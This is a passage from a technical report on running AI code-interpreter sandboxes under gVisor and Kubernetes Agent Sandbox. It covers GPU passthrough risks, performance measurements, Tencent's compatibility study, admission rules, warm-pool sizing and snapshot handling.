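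To translate commands for the NVIDIA driver, the Sentry needs to know the exact layout of each one, which NVIDIA can change in any release. gVisor therefore supports only selected driver versions and requires an exact match. Its list follows the versions available on GKE, Google's hosted Kubernetes service. Operators may have to wait for gVisor to support a newly fixed driver, which can delay security updates. They can make gVisor treat an unsupported driver as a supported version, but gVisor's developers don't accept bug reports from that setup.

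nvproxy accepts only commands on an allowlist, which the developers compiled by running many GPU programs. The Sentry's seccomp filter blocks the others, so a bug in an unsupported driver feature is out of reach even for an attacker who controls the Sentry. By default, gVisor allows the driver features for computation and basic management. Graphics and video need another option and expose more of the driver.

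When gVisor allows a command, however, the host driver receives almost the same parameters the untrusted program supplied. A malicious program can therefore trigger a driver bug through the Sentry's copy of the command, so gVisor's rule against passing system calls to the host gives little protection here. Google Cloud states that gVisor "doesn't mitigate all NVIDIA driver vulnerabilities", although it still protects against flaws in the rest of the Linux kernel.

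GPUs can also read and write memory without going through the processor. gVisor doesn't check the memory areas involved in these transfers and relies on NVIDIA's driver to keep them separate. Google Cloud advises against letting sandboxed pods take turns on one GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them from each other. A provider that follows this advice has to reserve a whole GPU for each sandbox that uses one, which is expensive if the model is idle between calls. The small virtual machines that GKE offers for sandboxing don't support GPUs, so they aren't an alternative.

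gVisor relays commands to TPUs, Google's own AI processors, in much the same way and with the same weakness. For version 5 and later, the host could use a hardware unit called an IOMMU to restrict which memory a TPU can access. gVisor's *TPU Support* notes that gVisor doesn't set this up, so the application has to do it.

The table lists the main options and their defaults in runsc.

| Option | What it exposes on the host | Default |
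|---|---|---|
| Gofer opens every file | Files in the container's mounts, which the Sentry can open only through the Gofer | Off |
| Directfs | The same files, plus the host's file-system calls | On |
| Overlay on the root file system | One hidden file that holds the sandbox's changes | On |
| Writable bind mount | The attached directory, including permanent changes to it | None unless the operator adds one |
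| gVisor's network stack | One packet socket for each virtual Ethernet device, and the host's packet-handling code | On |
| Host networking | Linux's socket calls and TCP/IP code | Off |
| No external network | No network device | Off |
| External network proxy | A connection to the proxy process | Off, experimental |
| GPU access | Allowed commands in NVIDIA's driver, and the GPU's access to memory | Off |
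| TPU access | Allowed commands in the TPU driver, and the TPU's access to memory | Off, but GKE turns it on for sandbox nodes with supported TPUs |

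## What gVisor costs in speed and compatibility

gVisor slows some programs down and lacks some Linux features. A program that mostly calculates runs about as fast as it would in an ordinary container. One that constantly opens small files or answers network requests can take several times as long.

### A simple model of the slowdown

The processor runs a program's own instructions directly, with or without gVisor, so adding up a column takes the same time either way. Most of the extra time comes from system calls, because the Sentry has to intercept and answer each one. As a first approximation:

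*T*<sub>gVisor</sub> ≈ *T*<sub>native</sub> + *N* × *c*

Here *T*<sub>native</sub> is the run time without gVisor, *N* is the number of system calls, and *c* is the extra time per call.

Tan and He timed `getpid`, which involves almost no work beyond the call itself, in *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021). On a server with an Intel Xeon E5-2650 v2 processor, the call took 62 nanoseconds on ordinary Linux, 830 on gVisor's KVM platform and 6,249 on the old ptrace platform. The added time per call, *c*, is therefore about 0.77 microseconds on KVM and 6.2 on ptrace. Systrap, today's default, probably falls between the two on a physical machine like this one, because gVisor's *Changing Platforms* recommends KVM for the best speed on physical machines and rates ptrace slower than Systrap in almost all cases.

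The table applies these costs to two illustrative cases. The run times and call counts are invented.

| | Fitting a forecast | Installing a package |
|---|---|---|
| Run time without gVisor | 10 s | 10 s |
| System calls | 5,000 | 400,000 |
| Extra time at 0.77 µs per call | 0.004 s (0.04%) | 0.31 s (3%) |
| Extra time at 6.2 µs per call | 0.03 s (0.3%) | 2.5 s (25%) |

A single value of *c* is too simple for the installation, because some calls require work outside the Sentry. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) compares three versions of the same system call. On KVM, the call took 0.63 microseconds when the Sentry handled it alone, 5.96 when the Sentry also made a host call, and 45.5 when it sent a request to the Gofer. If one in ten of the installation's calls went to the Gofer and took 45.5 microseconds, gVisor would add about 2.1 seconds instead of 0.31. Directfs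 and the root file system overlay, described in the previous section, now avoid most of those requests.

Real workloads follow the same pattern. Bogomolov tested Systrap on four. Video encoding makes few system calls, training a model on the CPU makes more, and compiling a C++ library makes very many because it reads and writes so many files. The Redis database is limited mainly by the speed of its system calls, since it does little work between network messages.

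The model leaves out the time it takes to obtain memory. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) explains that gVisor maintains two sets of memory mappings, one from the program to the Sentry and one from the Sentry to the host. Mapping new memory was therefore slower than in an ordinary container even without competing workloads. It slowed further as the researchers added up to seven other workloads to the machine, because all of them needed the same lock in the host's memory allocator. A pandas program that keeps creating large temporary tables can therefore run slower than you would expect from its system calls, and other customers' activity can slow it further.

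### Measurements from before Systrap

Many of the alarming figures about gVisor come from Young and colleagues' 2019 study, which used a server with two 8-core 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon processors. Opening and closing a file stored outside the sandbox took 518 microseconds in gVisor, 216 times as long as the 2.4 microseconds it took in an ordinary container. On the KVM platform, a 1 GB download ran at about a third of the normal speed, but a 1 MB download took about as long as usual.

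Importing Python libraries usually took two to four times as long in gVisor as in an ordinary container. Much of the delay came from fetching files through the Gofer. When the researchers put the libraries in a file system inside the Sentry's own memory, imports became 40–70% faster, and a few were faster than in the ordinary container.

Two years later, Tan and He reported much lower overhead at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, which had deployed more than 100,000 gVisor instances. Overhead was less than 1% for 70% of applications and less than 3% for another 25%. Most of these applications made fewer than 200,000 system calls per second, and most of the calls did far more work than `getpid`, so intercepting them added relatively little time.

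Ant's figures also reflect a lot of tuning. Its engineers profiled individual applications, rewrote slow parts of the Sentry and changed how the Go runtime schedules work. They also reduced the precision of its timers from nanoseconds to milliseconds. A provider that installs the standard version of gVisor may not get the same results.

Both studies are out of date because gVisor's default platform is now Systrap, a change announced on 13 June 2023 in *gVisor Systrap platform* (Perot, 2023). gVisor's *Performance Guide* is also out of date. Most of its measurements use ptrace, on cloud machines running Debian 9, a version of Linux released in 2017. In August 2026, a user asked on gVisor's mailing list why a disk test ran five to six times faster under gVisor than under runc, unlike the results in the guide (Junior, 2026, *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results*). Zach Koopmans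 replied that the guide was about six years old and "needs a refresh". Koopmans also thought something was wrong with the user's test, since gVisor shouldn't be that much faster.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *Goldilocks Isolation*, Moore and Zenla (2025) tested gVisor on Systrap, using a physical server with an 8-core 3.2 GHz Intel Xeon and 16 GB of memory. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, which sells a competing product, but their results match what the simple model predicts.

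| Test | Docker | gVisor |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for prime numbers | 367.84 events per second | 366.89 events per second |
| Web server answering 10,000 requests | 15 ms | 220 ms |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | Baseline | Roughly 1.7 to 2.6 times as long |

Moore and Zenla compare each system with Edera, which they describe as 5% slower than Docker and "59% faster than gVisor". The last row is a range because the second figure can mean either that Edera took 59% less time or that it worked at 1.59 times the speed.

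Their web-server result is a poor guide to other servers. In an anonymous blog post, *a tour of the gvisor front*, a similar test on Systrap ran about 5.8 times slower under gVisor, rather than 15 times. Hashing a 256 MB file, which is mostly calculation, took 1.41 times as long because the program made about 8,000 separate reads. These ratios are rough, since the tests were home-made and the post doesn't specify the hardware. They still suggest that a program that mostly calculates can slow down noticeably if it reads its data in small pieces.

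Much of this delay is hard to notice when chatting with a model. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents running in gVisor on Kubernetes. gVisor added about 2–5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and made sequential file reads take 20–40% longer. Each request to the language model took 500–3,000 milliseconds, so the added delay barely affected response times.

The provider still pays for the extra processor time. If package installations take 25% longer, a service that runs millions of them needs more machines, even if no user complains. Results vary between providers because Google, Ant Group and Modal use the faster patched kernels described earlier. A provider can get a reliable estimate only by running its own workload on its own nodes.

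### Linux features that are missing or different

When a program makes a system call that the Sentry doesn't implement, it usually gets the error ENOSYS, which Linux displays as "Function not implemented". *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security comparison of several products, gives two examples: io_uring, which Docker's default filter also blocks, and userfaultfd, which lets a program handle its own page faults.

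According to gVisor's *Applications*, the system calls that gVisor lacks are mostly alternatives to ones it supports, and most language runtimes and input/output libraries check which calls are available. A library that uses io_uring when it can will therefore normally fall back to ordinary reads and writes. The gVisor developers also run the regression tests of Python, Java, Node.js, PHP and Go before each release.

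Other gaps have no easy substitute:

- Code can't mount a disk image in a format such as ext4 from inside the sandbox, although the host can mount it and share the files.
- Code can't use KVM to start a virtual machine of its own.
- Most special hardware doesn't work, apart from NVIDIA GPUs and Google's TPUs.
- Firewall tools work only in part. gVisor aims to support enough of iptables to run Docker.
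- Code can create cgroups inside the sandbox and measure what each one uses, but gVisor doesn't enforce their limits.

Without cgroup limits inside the sandbox, a provider can't reserve memory for a command server that shares the sandbox with the Jupyter kernel. The host can limit the sandbox's total memory, but a faulty pandas join may use so much of it that the server can't respond.

Lists of compatibility gaps soon go out of date. For example, gVisor added systemd support in September 2026. A separate gVisor page lists programs people have tested, including the coding agents Claude Code and OpenClaw, and describes compatibility problems as rare. But a code interpreter may have to run any program a model installs, and a short list of popular applications can't cover them all.

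### Tencent's comparison

The Chinese technology company Tencent tested compatibility on a much larger scale. It uses gVisor for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts programming tasks and is rewarded for successful attempts. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports 74,379 paired runs of test cases from ten coding datasets. Tencent ran each case once in an ordinary runc container and once under gVisor, then fixed problems and measured gVisor again.

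The last column shows gVisor's pass rate after the fixes minus runc's, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Cases | runc | gVisor before fixes | gVisor after fixes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| terminal-bench2 | 89 | 100.00% | 94.38% | 97.75% | −2.25 |
| Multi-SWE-bench | 1,632 | 70.16% | 72.49% | 73.16% | +3.00 |
| Multi-SWE-RL | 7,046 | 27.73% | 20.49% | 26.81% | −0.92 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 93.00% | 92.67% | 93.00% | 0.00 |
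| SWE-bench Not Verified | 1,794 | 97.94% | 97.94% | 97.94% | 0.00 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 90.15% | 90.97% | 90.97% | +0.82 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 100.00% | 99.60% | 100.00% | 0.00 |
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 86.75% | 88.27% | 88.27% | +1.52 |
| SWE-rebench | 21,336 | 83.33% | 83.33% | 83.77% | +0.44 |
| SWE-smith | 38,513 | 99.37% | 97.42% | 99.31% | −0.06 |
| Total | 74,379 | 86.78% | 85.18% | 86.91% | +0.13 |

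The fixes raised gVisor's total by about 1.7 points, or nearly 1,300 cases. Multi-SWE-RL and SWE-smith account for about 90% of that gain. Many failures came from a few software projects, including trio and syncthing, so one fix could repair hundreds of cases.

To find the causes, Tencent first filtered out random differences and kept the cases that failed only under gVisor. It then used AI models to diagnose thousands of cases from their logs and source code, and the team reviewed more than 100 representative cases in depth. Some failures came from gVisor, but others came from faulty tests, setup differences, or programs that depended on exact timing.

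#### The tmux busy loop

Tencent noticed that its test machines were using far more processor time than expected. In each agent's container, tmux, which keeps terminal sessions open in the background, was using 96.6% of a processor core while doing nothing useful, compared with almost none under runc.

The fault was in gVisor's version of `poll`, a system call that programs use to wait for activity on several files or connections. For each one, the program sets a field called `events` to specify what to watch for, and the kernel writes the result in a second field, `revents`, but gVisor wrote to both. As a result, libevent, the library that tmux uses, failed to remove a closed file from its list. Each later call to `poll` returned immediately with an error about that file, and tmux called it again without pausing.

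After Tencent fixed `poll`, tmux's CPU use fell to zero. A test can pass while this loop runs, so pass rates alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

#### Missing calls and files

One test case from syncthing, a program that synchronises files between computers, exposed two gaps in gVisor. gVisor had no `copy_file_range`, a call that copies data between files without passing it through the program, so 16 smaller tests failed with "function not implemented". Another test emptied an existing file, then timed out because gVisor never sent the notification that Linux usually sends when a file changes. Tencent added both features.

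Programs also read system information from special files under `/proc` and `/sys`, and gVisor lacked some of these. One missing file gives the maximum size of a pipe. Wurlitzer needs that file; it is a Python library, often used in Jupyter notebooks, that captures the output of compiled code. Gaps like this are usually easy to fix once someone has found them.

gVisor also had faults in how it handled terminals. On Linux, closing a terminal sends a signal that normally ends the program running in it. gVisor didn't send this signal, so a program could keep running after its terminal closed. The gVisor project has merged more than ten of Tencent's fixes, so other users get them too.

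#### Timing races and unreliable tests

An Android build of the email program Thunderbird often failed under gVisor with the message "Unable to delete directory". Its build tool, Gradle, deleted old files while running tests, so one part of the build could write to a directory while another tried to remove it. This is a race, meaning that the outcome depends on which operation happens first.

The same command also failed in five of seven runs under runc. gVisor's slower system calls made the collision more likely, but the bug was in the build. Tencent fixed it by running the deletion and the tests as separate commands.

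A test for the website generator Jekyll failed during the gVisor run for a reason unrelated to gVisor. It passed only if another test had already loaded a certain plugin, and the testing software ran the tests in random order, so it had about a one-in-three chance of failing with or without gVisor.

### How much the totals prove

The comparison is good evidence that gVisor can run ordinary development software. It is weaker evidence for Tencent's conclusion that switching from runc reduces correctness very little, because both runtimes can pass the same number of cases without passing the same ones. If 50 cases passed only under runc and another 50 passed only under gVisor, the totals would match despite 100 differences.

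The dataset figures show that some differences cancelled out. After the fixes, runc passed about 90 more cases than gVisor across three datasets, and gVisor passed about 186 more than runc across four others. At least about 276 cases therefore had different results, and the true number may be higher because differences can also cancel out within a dataset. A provider would most like to know how many cases pass under runc but still fail under gVisor, and these totals show only that there are at least about 90.

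gVisor's lead of 3 points on Multi-SWE-bench also needs an explanation, since a substitute for Linux shouldn't run Linux software better than Linux does. Unreliable tests could account for some of it. The procedure may also have favoured gVisor, because Tencent investigated the cases that failed only under gVisor, and its remedies included correcting the tests and their setup. If those corrections applied to the second gVisor run but not to the runc figures, they would have raised gVisor's score without making it more compatible. Tencent did repeat runs on its core datasets to rule out isolated random failures.

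Cases that fail under both gVisor and runc are weak evidence about compatibility. In Multi-SWE-RL, about 72% of cases failed even under runc, largely because Tencent was still adapting its test software to that dataset. The comparison also focuses on CPU workloads, so it doesn't test gVisor's GPU support.

Tan and colleagues run Tencent's container systems, which already use millions of gVisor sandboxes a day, so they have an interest in showing that gVisor was a sound choice. However, they published the datasets where gVisor did worse, and anyone can inspect the fixes. An independent team could resolve much of the remaining doubt by running every case several times under both runtimes and publishing the individual results.

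### When a model blames its own code

Compatibility faults are especially troublesome for a model that writes and corrects code in a loop. Before Tencent's fix, Python code that called `os.copy_file_range` would have ended with this error:

```
OSError: [Errno 38] Function not implemented
```

An experienced Linux programmer would suspect the kernel, but a model might look for an unfinished function in its own program, rewrite correct code, and use several more turns on the problem. Faults without a clear message are even harder to diagnose. If a program waits for a notification that never arrives, the model gets only a timeout and may attribute it to a large file or a slow algorithm.

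In reinforcement learning, if a correct solution fails because of the sandbox, training treats it as a wrong answer. If this happens often enough, the model could learn to avoid a good method.

Tan and colleagues recommend first running the failing command under runc to see whether the fault is specific to gVisor. The model can't do this from inside the sandbox because it can't change its own runtime. The provider shouldn't do it automatically on a shared node either, since that would run untrusted code without gVisor's protection. Instead, the provider can run the command on a separate test machine that holds no customer data or credentials.

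The provider can also use the tool's instructions to tell the model about gVisor's known gaps, and can add a note when a program fails with ENOSYS. The note should present the sandbox as only one possible cause, because a model that attributes every error to gVisor will stop checking its own code for bugs.

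## How Kubernetes creates, assigns and ends sandboxes

runsc starts a sandbox on the machine where it runs. A service with thousands of users also has to choose a machine for each session, connect each user to the right sandbox and delete the sandbox afterwards. Kubernetes does this with controllers, programs that compare a stored description of what should exist with what is actually running, then start or stop things until the two match.

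### From a pod description to a running Sentry

Kubernetes selects gVisor through a small object called a RuntimeClass, which links a name to a runtime installed on the nodes:

```
apiVersion: node.k8s.io/v1
kind: RuntimeClass
metadata:
  name: gvisor
handler: runsc
```

A pod description that contains the line `runtimeClassName: gvisor` then goes through these steps:

1. The provider's software sends the description to the API server, which handles every change to the cluster. The API server checks the sender's permissions, applies any admission rules (described below) and stores the description.
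2. The scheduler picks a node that has the right labels and enough unreserved processor time and memory.
3. The kubelet, a Kubernetes program on each node, sees that the pod belongs to its node. It looks up the RuntimeClass and tells containerd to create a pod with the handler `runsc`.
4. containerd finds `runsc` in its own settings and starts gVisor's shim, a helper process that turns containerd's requests into runsc commands.
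5. runsc starts a Sentry with a placeholder container, whose only job is to keep the pod open.
6. The kubelet tells containerd to add the real containers, such as the one with the Jupyter kernel. The shim adds them to the same Sentry.

If the RuntimeClass doesn't exist, or containerd has no runtime under that name, the pod fails to start. Leaving out the `runtimeClassName` line is more dangerous, because Kubernetes then uses the node's default runtime, which is usually runc. The pod still starts, pandas works, and the operator gets no warning that the code is using the node's kernel directly.

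When the provider deletes a pod, the kubelet signals the pod's programs to stop, waits up to 30 seconds by default, and then kills any that are still running. With gVisor, this ends the Sentry and every process in the sandbox, including any that left the Jupyter kernel's process group to avoid signals sent to the group. If the node can't reach the API server, the code may keep running until the connection returns or the provider shuts down the machine.

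### Containers in one pod share a Sentry

The pod is gVisor's unit of isolation. Each container in a pod has its own file tree and Gofer, but they all share one Sentry, network stack and memory file. The checkpoint feature, which saves a running sandbox to disk, also covers the whole pod. According to gVisor's *Checkpoint/Restore*, an operator sets the save location for the whole sandbox once, on the pod's first container.

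Two customers should therefore never share a pod, even in separate containers. The provider's own secrets should also be kept out of customers' pods. Operators often add a helper container to a pod, for example to send its logs to a storage service, but a helper that holds a key should run in a separate pod. In a shared pod, ordinary code in the Jupyter container can't read the helper's files, but an attacker who takes over the Sentry, as the use-after-free flaw from October 2026 allowed, can read the memory of every container. The containers also share the loopback address, so even ordinary code can connect to any port the helper has open there.

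### What a Kubernetes namespace separates

A Kubernetes namespace is a named group of objects in the API server. It has little in common with a Linux namespace, which restricts what a process can see. Two teams can both have a pod called `python` if they use different Kubernetes namespaces. An operator can let a team delete pods only in its own namespace, or limit the total memory that pods in a namespace can reserve.

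None of this confines code that is already running. Pods from two namespaces can run on the same node and share the host kernel. They can also connect to each other unless a network policy blocks it. Enterprise Gateway gives each Jupyter kernel its own namespace, which limits what each pod's credentials can do in the cluster but adds no barrier between one customer's Python process and another's.

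Code that escapes to a node can also threaten other machines. Superuser, an online magazine about open-source infrastructure, describes how an attacker on the host kernel can move across the cluster and take over the programs that manage it. The kubelet's credentials, for example, give access to the secrets of every pod on that node. Providers can limit the damage by running sandboxes on different nodes from their own databases and services.

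### The Agent Sandbox resources

Kubernetes was designed mainly for servers that run as several identical copies, where another copy can take over if one fails. A code-interpreter session is different because it has one user, one set of files and one Jupyter kernel with variables in memory. An operator can approximate this setup with standard Kubernetes objects, but each session needs several of them. The Kubernetes project calls managing them at scale an "operational nightmare".

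Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced Agent Sandbox in November 2025 as an official Kubernetes subproject to fill this gap. By November 2026 it had reached version 1.0.2. It adds four types of object:

| Resource | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | One pod with a stable name and, if needed, its own disk |
| SandboxTemplate | The settings for many similar sandboxes |
| SandboxWarmPool | How many sandboxes to keep ready, and which template to use |
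| SandboxClaim | A request for one sandbox from a pool |

The current version of these definitions is `v1beta1`. According to Agent Sandbox's *v1alpha1 to v1beta1 Migration Guide*, release 1.0.0 removed `v1alpha1`, so many examples from early 2026 no longer work. Claims in those examples name a template, but a claim must now name a warm pool.

A Sandbox object doesn't necessarily have strong isolation, because it doesn't require a particular runtime (Red Hat, 2026). The first example in Agent Sandbox's *Overview* has no `runtimeClassName`, so on most clusters it creates an ordinary runc container. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation* shows how to add that field.

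### From claim to deletion

Suppose a provider has created a template called `python` and a warm pool, `python-pool`, that uses it. The pool's controller has already started the pods. When a user uploads sales.csv, the provider's application creates this claim:

```
apiVersion: extensions.agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: SandboxClaim
metadata:
  name: session-4711
spec:
  warmPoolRef:
    name: python-pool
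  lifecycle:
    shutdownTime: "2026-12-05T15:20:00Z"
    shutdownPolicy: Delete
```

Agent Sandbox's *Runtime API* explains what happens next:

1. The controller takes a sandbox from the pool and makes the claim its owner. From then on, the pool no longer manages or replaces that sandbox.
2. The pool starts a new sandbox to fill the gap.
3. The controller writes the sandbox's name and network address into the claim's status. The application reads them there and sends the file and the model's code, either directly or through a router that forwards requests by sandbox name.
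4. At the shutdown time, the controller deletes the claim, its sandbox and the pod. The application can also delete the claim earlier.

The shutdown time is a fixed moment, not a limit on inactivity. To end sessions after 20 idle minutes, as OpenAI does, an application has to postpone the shutdown after each call or delete idle claims itself. A claim without a shutdown time never expires, so if the application crashes and loses its record of the claim, the sandbox keeps running and costing money.

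The default shutdown policy is `Retain`. When a claim expires under this policy, the controller deletes its sandbox but keeps the claim in the API server as a record. If an operator created the Sandbox directly, without a claim, `Retain` deletes the pod but keeps the Sandbox object and its disks, so the user's files remain in storage until someone deletes the object. The `DeleteForeground` policy keeps the claim visible until the pod has stopped, so the provider can confirm that the session has ended.

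A provider can also suspend a sandbox, which deletes the pod but keeps its disks and the files on them. Resuming the sandbox creates a new pod and attaches the same disks. The sales table in the Jupyter kernel's memory is lost unless the provider has saved a checkpoint. By default, a failed pod stays failed. The `Recreate` setting starts a replacement instead, but everything in the failed pod's memory is lost. The service should tell the model about either loss, as it does when the Jupyter kernel restarts.

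### The rules Google enforces at admission

Omitting one line from a sandbox's description can make it run as an ordinary container instead of under gVisor, so relying on every engineer to remember that line is risky. An admission rule makes the API server reject an unsafe description before anything starts. Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* lists the rules in Google's managed version, and Agent Sandbox's *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* explains the reasons for a nearly identical open-source set.

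| Rule | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| gVisor as the runtime | The pod starts under runc, and the code uses the node's kernel |
| Node selector and toleration for gVisor nodes | The scheduler picks a node without gVisor, or can't use the nodes reserved for it |
| A non-root user | The code starts as root inside the sandbox and can interfere with programs under other accounts |
| No capabilities | The code keeps special powers, such as changing network settings |
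| Processor and memory limits | One faulty program takes resources from everything else on the node |
| No privileged containers | The code gets access to host devices and loses most other restrictions |
| No host network, process list or shared memory | The code reaches services meant only for the node, or interferes with its processes |
| No host directories | The code reads the node's files or uses Docker's control socket |
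| No host ports | The sandbox takes over a port on the node and bypasses network rules |
| No custom kernel settings | The pod changes how a shared kernel behaves |
| No service-account tokens or certificates | The code can log in to the API server |

Some of these rules overlap with gVisor's own protection. For example, root inside a gVisor sandbox has power only over what the Sentry manages. But the rules still help if someone finds a flaw in the Sentry.

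The open-source policy checks every container in the pod, including those that run briefly during setup. Otherwise an attacker could combine a harmless main container with a privileged setup container. The policy's tests include this attack, and the API server rejects it.

The open-source rules apply only to Sandbox objects. Anyone with permission to create ordinary pods can bypass them, so an operator has to restrict that permission or write similar rules for pods. Errors can also be hard to find. If a template breaks a rule, the API server may not return an error until a claim tries to use the template. The error then appears in the controller's log, while the user waits for a session that never starts.

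Google's list doesn't include limits on the number of processes or disk space, or restrictions on where container images come from. An operator has to add these separately.

### How large a warm pool needs to be

The Kubernetes project estimates that starting a new pod adds about a second. A code interpreter often takes longer to become ready, because the node may have to download the image, and then the Jupyter kernel has to start and import pandas. In a warm pool, these steps happen before the user arrives.

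If claims arrive at an average rate of λ per second and each replacement takes *R* seconds, the pool needs about this many sandboxes:

*N* = λ × *R*

If users claim 5 sandboxes a second and each takes 20 seconds to replace, *N* is 100, because users claim 100 more in that time.

A pool of exactly 100 has no margin, because claims don't arrive evenly. Telephone engineers solved the same problem a century ago, when they had to decide how many lines an exchange needed. If claims arrive independently, and a claim that finds the pool empty starts its own sandbox from scratch, Erlang's loss formula gives the share of claims that have to wait for a full start:

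share = (*a*<sup>*N*</sup> / *N*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + *a*<sup>*N*</sup>/*N*!)

Here *a* is λ × *R*, or 100 in this example, and *N* is the size of the pool, including sandboxes that are still starting.

| Pool size | Claims that find it empty |
|---|---|
| 100 | 7.6% |
| 110 | 2.7% |
| 120 | 0.6% |
| 130 | 0.06% |

A margin of 20 or 30 is enough for random variation, but not for a teacher asking 200 students to open the tool at once or a customer starting hundreds of sessions from a script. For these cases a provider needs a larger pool, a limit on how fast each customer can make claims, or both.

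Waiting sandboxes also cost money. Google's sample template reserves a quarter of a processor and 512 MiB of memory per sandbox, so a pool of 120 idle sandboxes reserves 30 processors and 60 GiB. Starting sandboxes faster is often better than adding more. If replacement took 5 seconds instead of 20, the same traffic would need about 25 sandboxes plus a margin.

Royal and Hockin (2026) report in *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* that Google's version can allocate 300 sandboxes per second in each cluster, with 90% of allocations finishing within 200 milliseconds. Both work for Google, and they don't describe the test behind these figures, which cover only allocation. To keep allocating 300 sandboxes a second when each takes 20 seconds to replace, a provider would need a pool of about 6,000. Google offers suspended virtual machines as a cheaper reserve for refilling the pool.

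Kubernetes sets a pod's environment variables and disks when it creates the pod, so a claim that specifies its own variables or disks can't use the pool and always starts a new sandbox. A provider that wants fast starts should use the same settings for everyone, then send each user's files and options to a server inside the sandbox after the claim.

#### Waiting sandboxes can be out of date

If the provider fixes a security flaw in its container image and updates the template, the default strategy, `OnReplenish`, keeps the sandboxes already in the pool, so the next users still get the flawed image. The alternative, `Recreate`, immediately deletes unclaimed sandboxes and starts new ones, which can leave the pool short for a while. Neither strategy changes sandboxes that users have already claimed.

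Updating gVisor on the nodes doesn't change the template, so the controller doesn't treat the waiting sandboxes as out of date, even with `Recreate`. They keep running under the old Sentry. After a gVisor security fix, the operator has to delete the waiting sandboxes or replace the nodes.

### Saving and restoring a running sandbox

Saving a running sandbox is easier with gVisor than with an ordinary container, because the Sentry manages all the state that has to be saved. `runsc checkpoint` writes this state to disk, and `runsc restore` loads it into a new sandbox.

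By default, gVisor restores a sandbox in two stages. First it loads the Sentry's own records, such as the process table, and lets the programs continue. Then it loads their memory in the background. If a Python thread needs part of the sales table that hasn't loaded yet, the Sentry pauses the thread and fetches that part before anything else.

Restoring used to be slow. In tests that gVisor published on 12 November 2026, its developers restored a 2 GiB sandbox with the old and new methods:

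| Location of the saved files | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A slow disk | 5,106 ms | 939 ms |
| The host's page cache | 651 ms | 71 ms |

That is about 5 times faster from disk and 9 times faster from the page cache. In the disk test, gVisor now reads at the disk's full speed.

Restoring from a snapshot can be much faster than starting from scratch because it skips the slow library imports. *Memory Snapshots* (Belotti, 2025) reports that importing PyTorch, a machine-learning library, makes about 26,000 system calls. At Modal, which runs customers' code under gVisor, a small program that imports PyTorch took about 5 seconds to start normally and a median of 1.05 seconds from a snapshot. These figures predate gVisor's recent improvements.

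Restoring a sandbox on a cloud service is likely to take longer than the 71 milliseconds in gVisor's test. Google's version, Pod snapshots, stores the files remotely. Google Cloud's *About GKE Pod snapshots* estimates that restoring the Sentry alone typically takes a few seconds, and memory may still be loading after that.

#### What survives a restore

A Pod snapshot includes the memory of every process and any changes to the container's own files. It leaves out persistent disks, which a provider has to save separately. Connections inside the sandbox survive, so a server there can stay connected to the Jupyter kernel. Connections to the outside close, and the pod gets a new network address. A gateway outside the sandbox therefore has to find the pod again and reconnect to all five of the Jupyter kernel's ports.

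When a stored sandbox resumes, its time of day jumps forward to the present, but the clock that programs normally use for timeouts continues from where it stopped. A download with 10 seconds left before its timeout still has 10 seconds after a night in storage. However, its connection has closed, so the program has to restart the download.

A snapshot also depends on the processor it was taken on. When programs start, they often check which instructions the processor supports and use the fastest ones. If the snapshot is restored on a machine that lacks one of those instructions, the program crashes. Belotti gives the example of an Amazon machine type that lacks an instruction found on Modal's other machines. Modal therefore keeps several snapshots of the same program. gVisor checks the processor's features before it restores a snapshot, and an operator can hide features that only some machines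 have.

Google also requires a full snapshot to be restored on the same gVisor version that created it. A provider that updates gVisor every few weeks therefore can't rely on full snapshots to keep a session for 30 days, the period Anthropic offers. Google's files-only snapshots have looser requirements, but they restore only the user's charts and installed packages, not the variables.

### Agent Substrate

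A user may run three lines of code and then read the answer for ten minutes, while the idle sandbox still reserves memory. Checkpoints let a provider save the session and use its memory for someone else, but this is slow in Kubernetes because suspending or resuming a session requires several changes through the API server and creating or deleting a pod. Agent Sandbox's developers already publish settings that prevent the traffic used to refill warm pools from delaying users' claims.

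Google introduced Agent Substrate, a separate open-source project, in May 2026 to avoid this bottleneck. Royal and Hockin explain that it keeps computing capacity running in Kubernetes and uses its own small control system to move sessions on and off that capacity. They designed it for millions of tool calls that each take less than a second. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* adds that the combination can save idle sandboxes automatically and resume them in milliseconds.

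Neither source gives measurements for Agent Substrate. Agent Substrate also complicates the security argument. With one pod per session, a provider can delete the pod and be sure its processes are gone. If sessions from different customers take turns on the same capacity, their separation also depends on the software that swaps them.

### Cleaning up between users

It is unsafe to clean a used sandbox and return it to the pool when nobody has read the code that ran in it, even though this would use the fewest resources. The cleaning program would have to find every leftover file, background process, changed library and altered shell setting, and it would run in an environment that the previous user's code may have changed. If that code replaced the command that lists files, the cleaning program could get a false list.

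Agent Sandbox avoids the problem by never returning a claimed sandbox to the pool. Deleting the sandbox's pod removes the Sentry, the memory file and the overlay that holds temporary changes. Persistent disks, shared directories, logs and snapshots can remain, so the provider needs a separate deletion rule for each.

Old network addresses can also cause mistakes, because Kubernetes may give a pod's address to a new pod after the first one ends. According to Agent Sandbox, the address in a claim's status can be briefly out of date. An application that keeps using an old address could send one customer's sales.csv to another customer's sandbox. It is safer to send requests through the router, by sandbox name, and to stop sending them as soon as a claim ends.

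### Secrets and other people's data in snapshots

A snapshot contains whatever was in memory, including the sales table, any password the user typed and the Jupyter kernel's secret key. The snapshot files stay in storage after the pod is gone. According to Google Cloud's *Restore a workload from a Pod snapshot*, deleting the PodSnapshot object also deletes its files, so a provider that promises to erase a session has to delete that object too.

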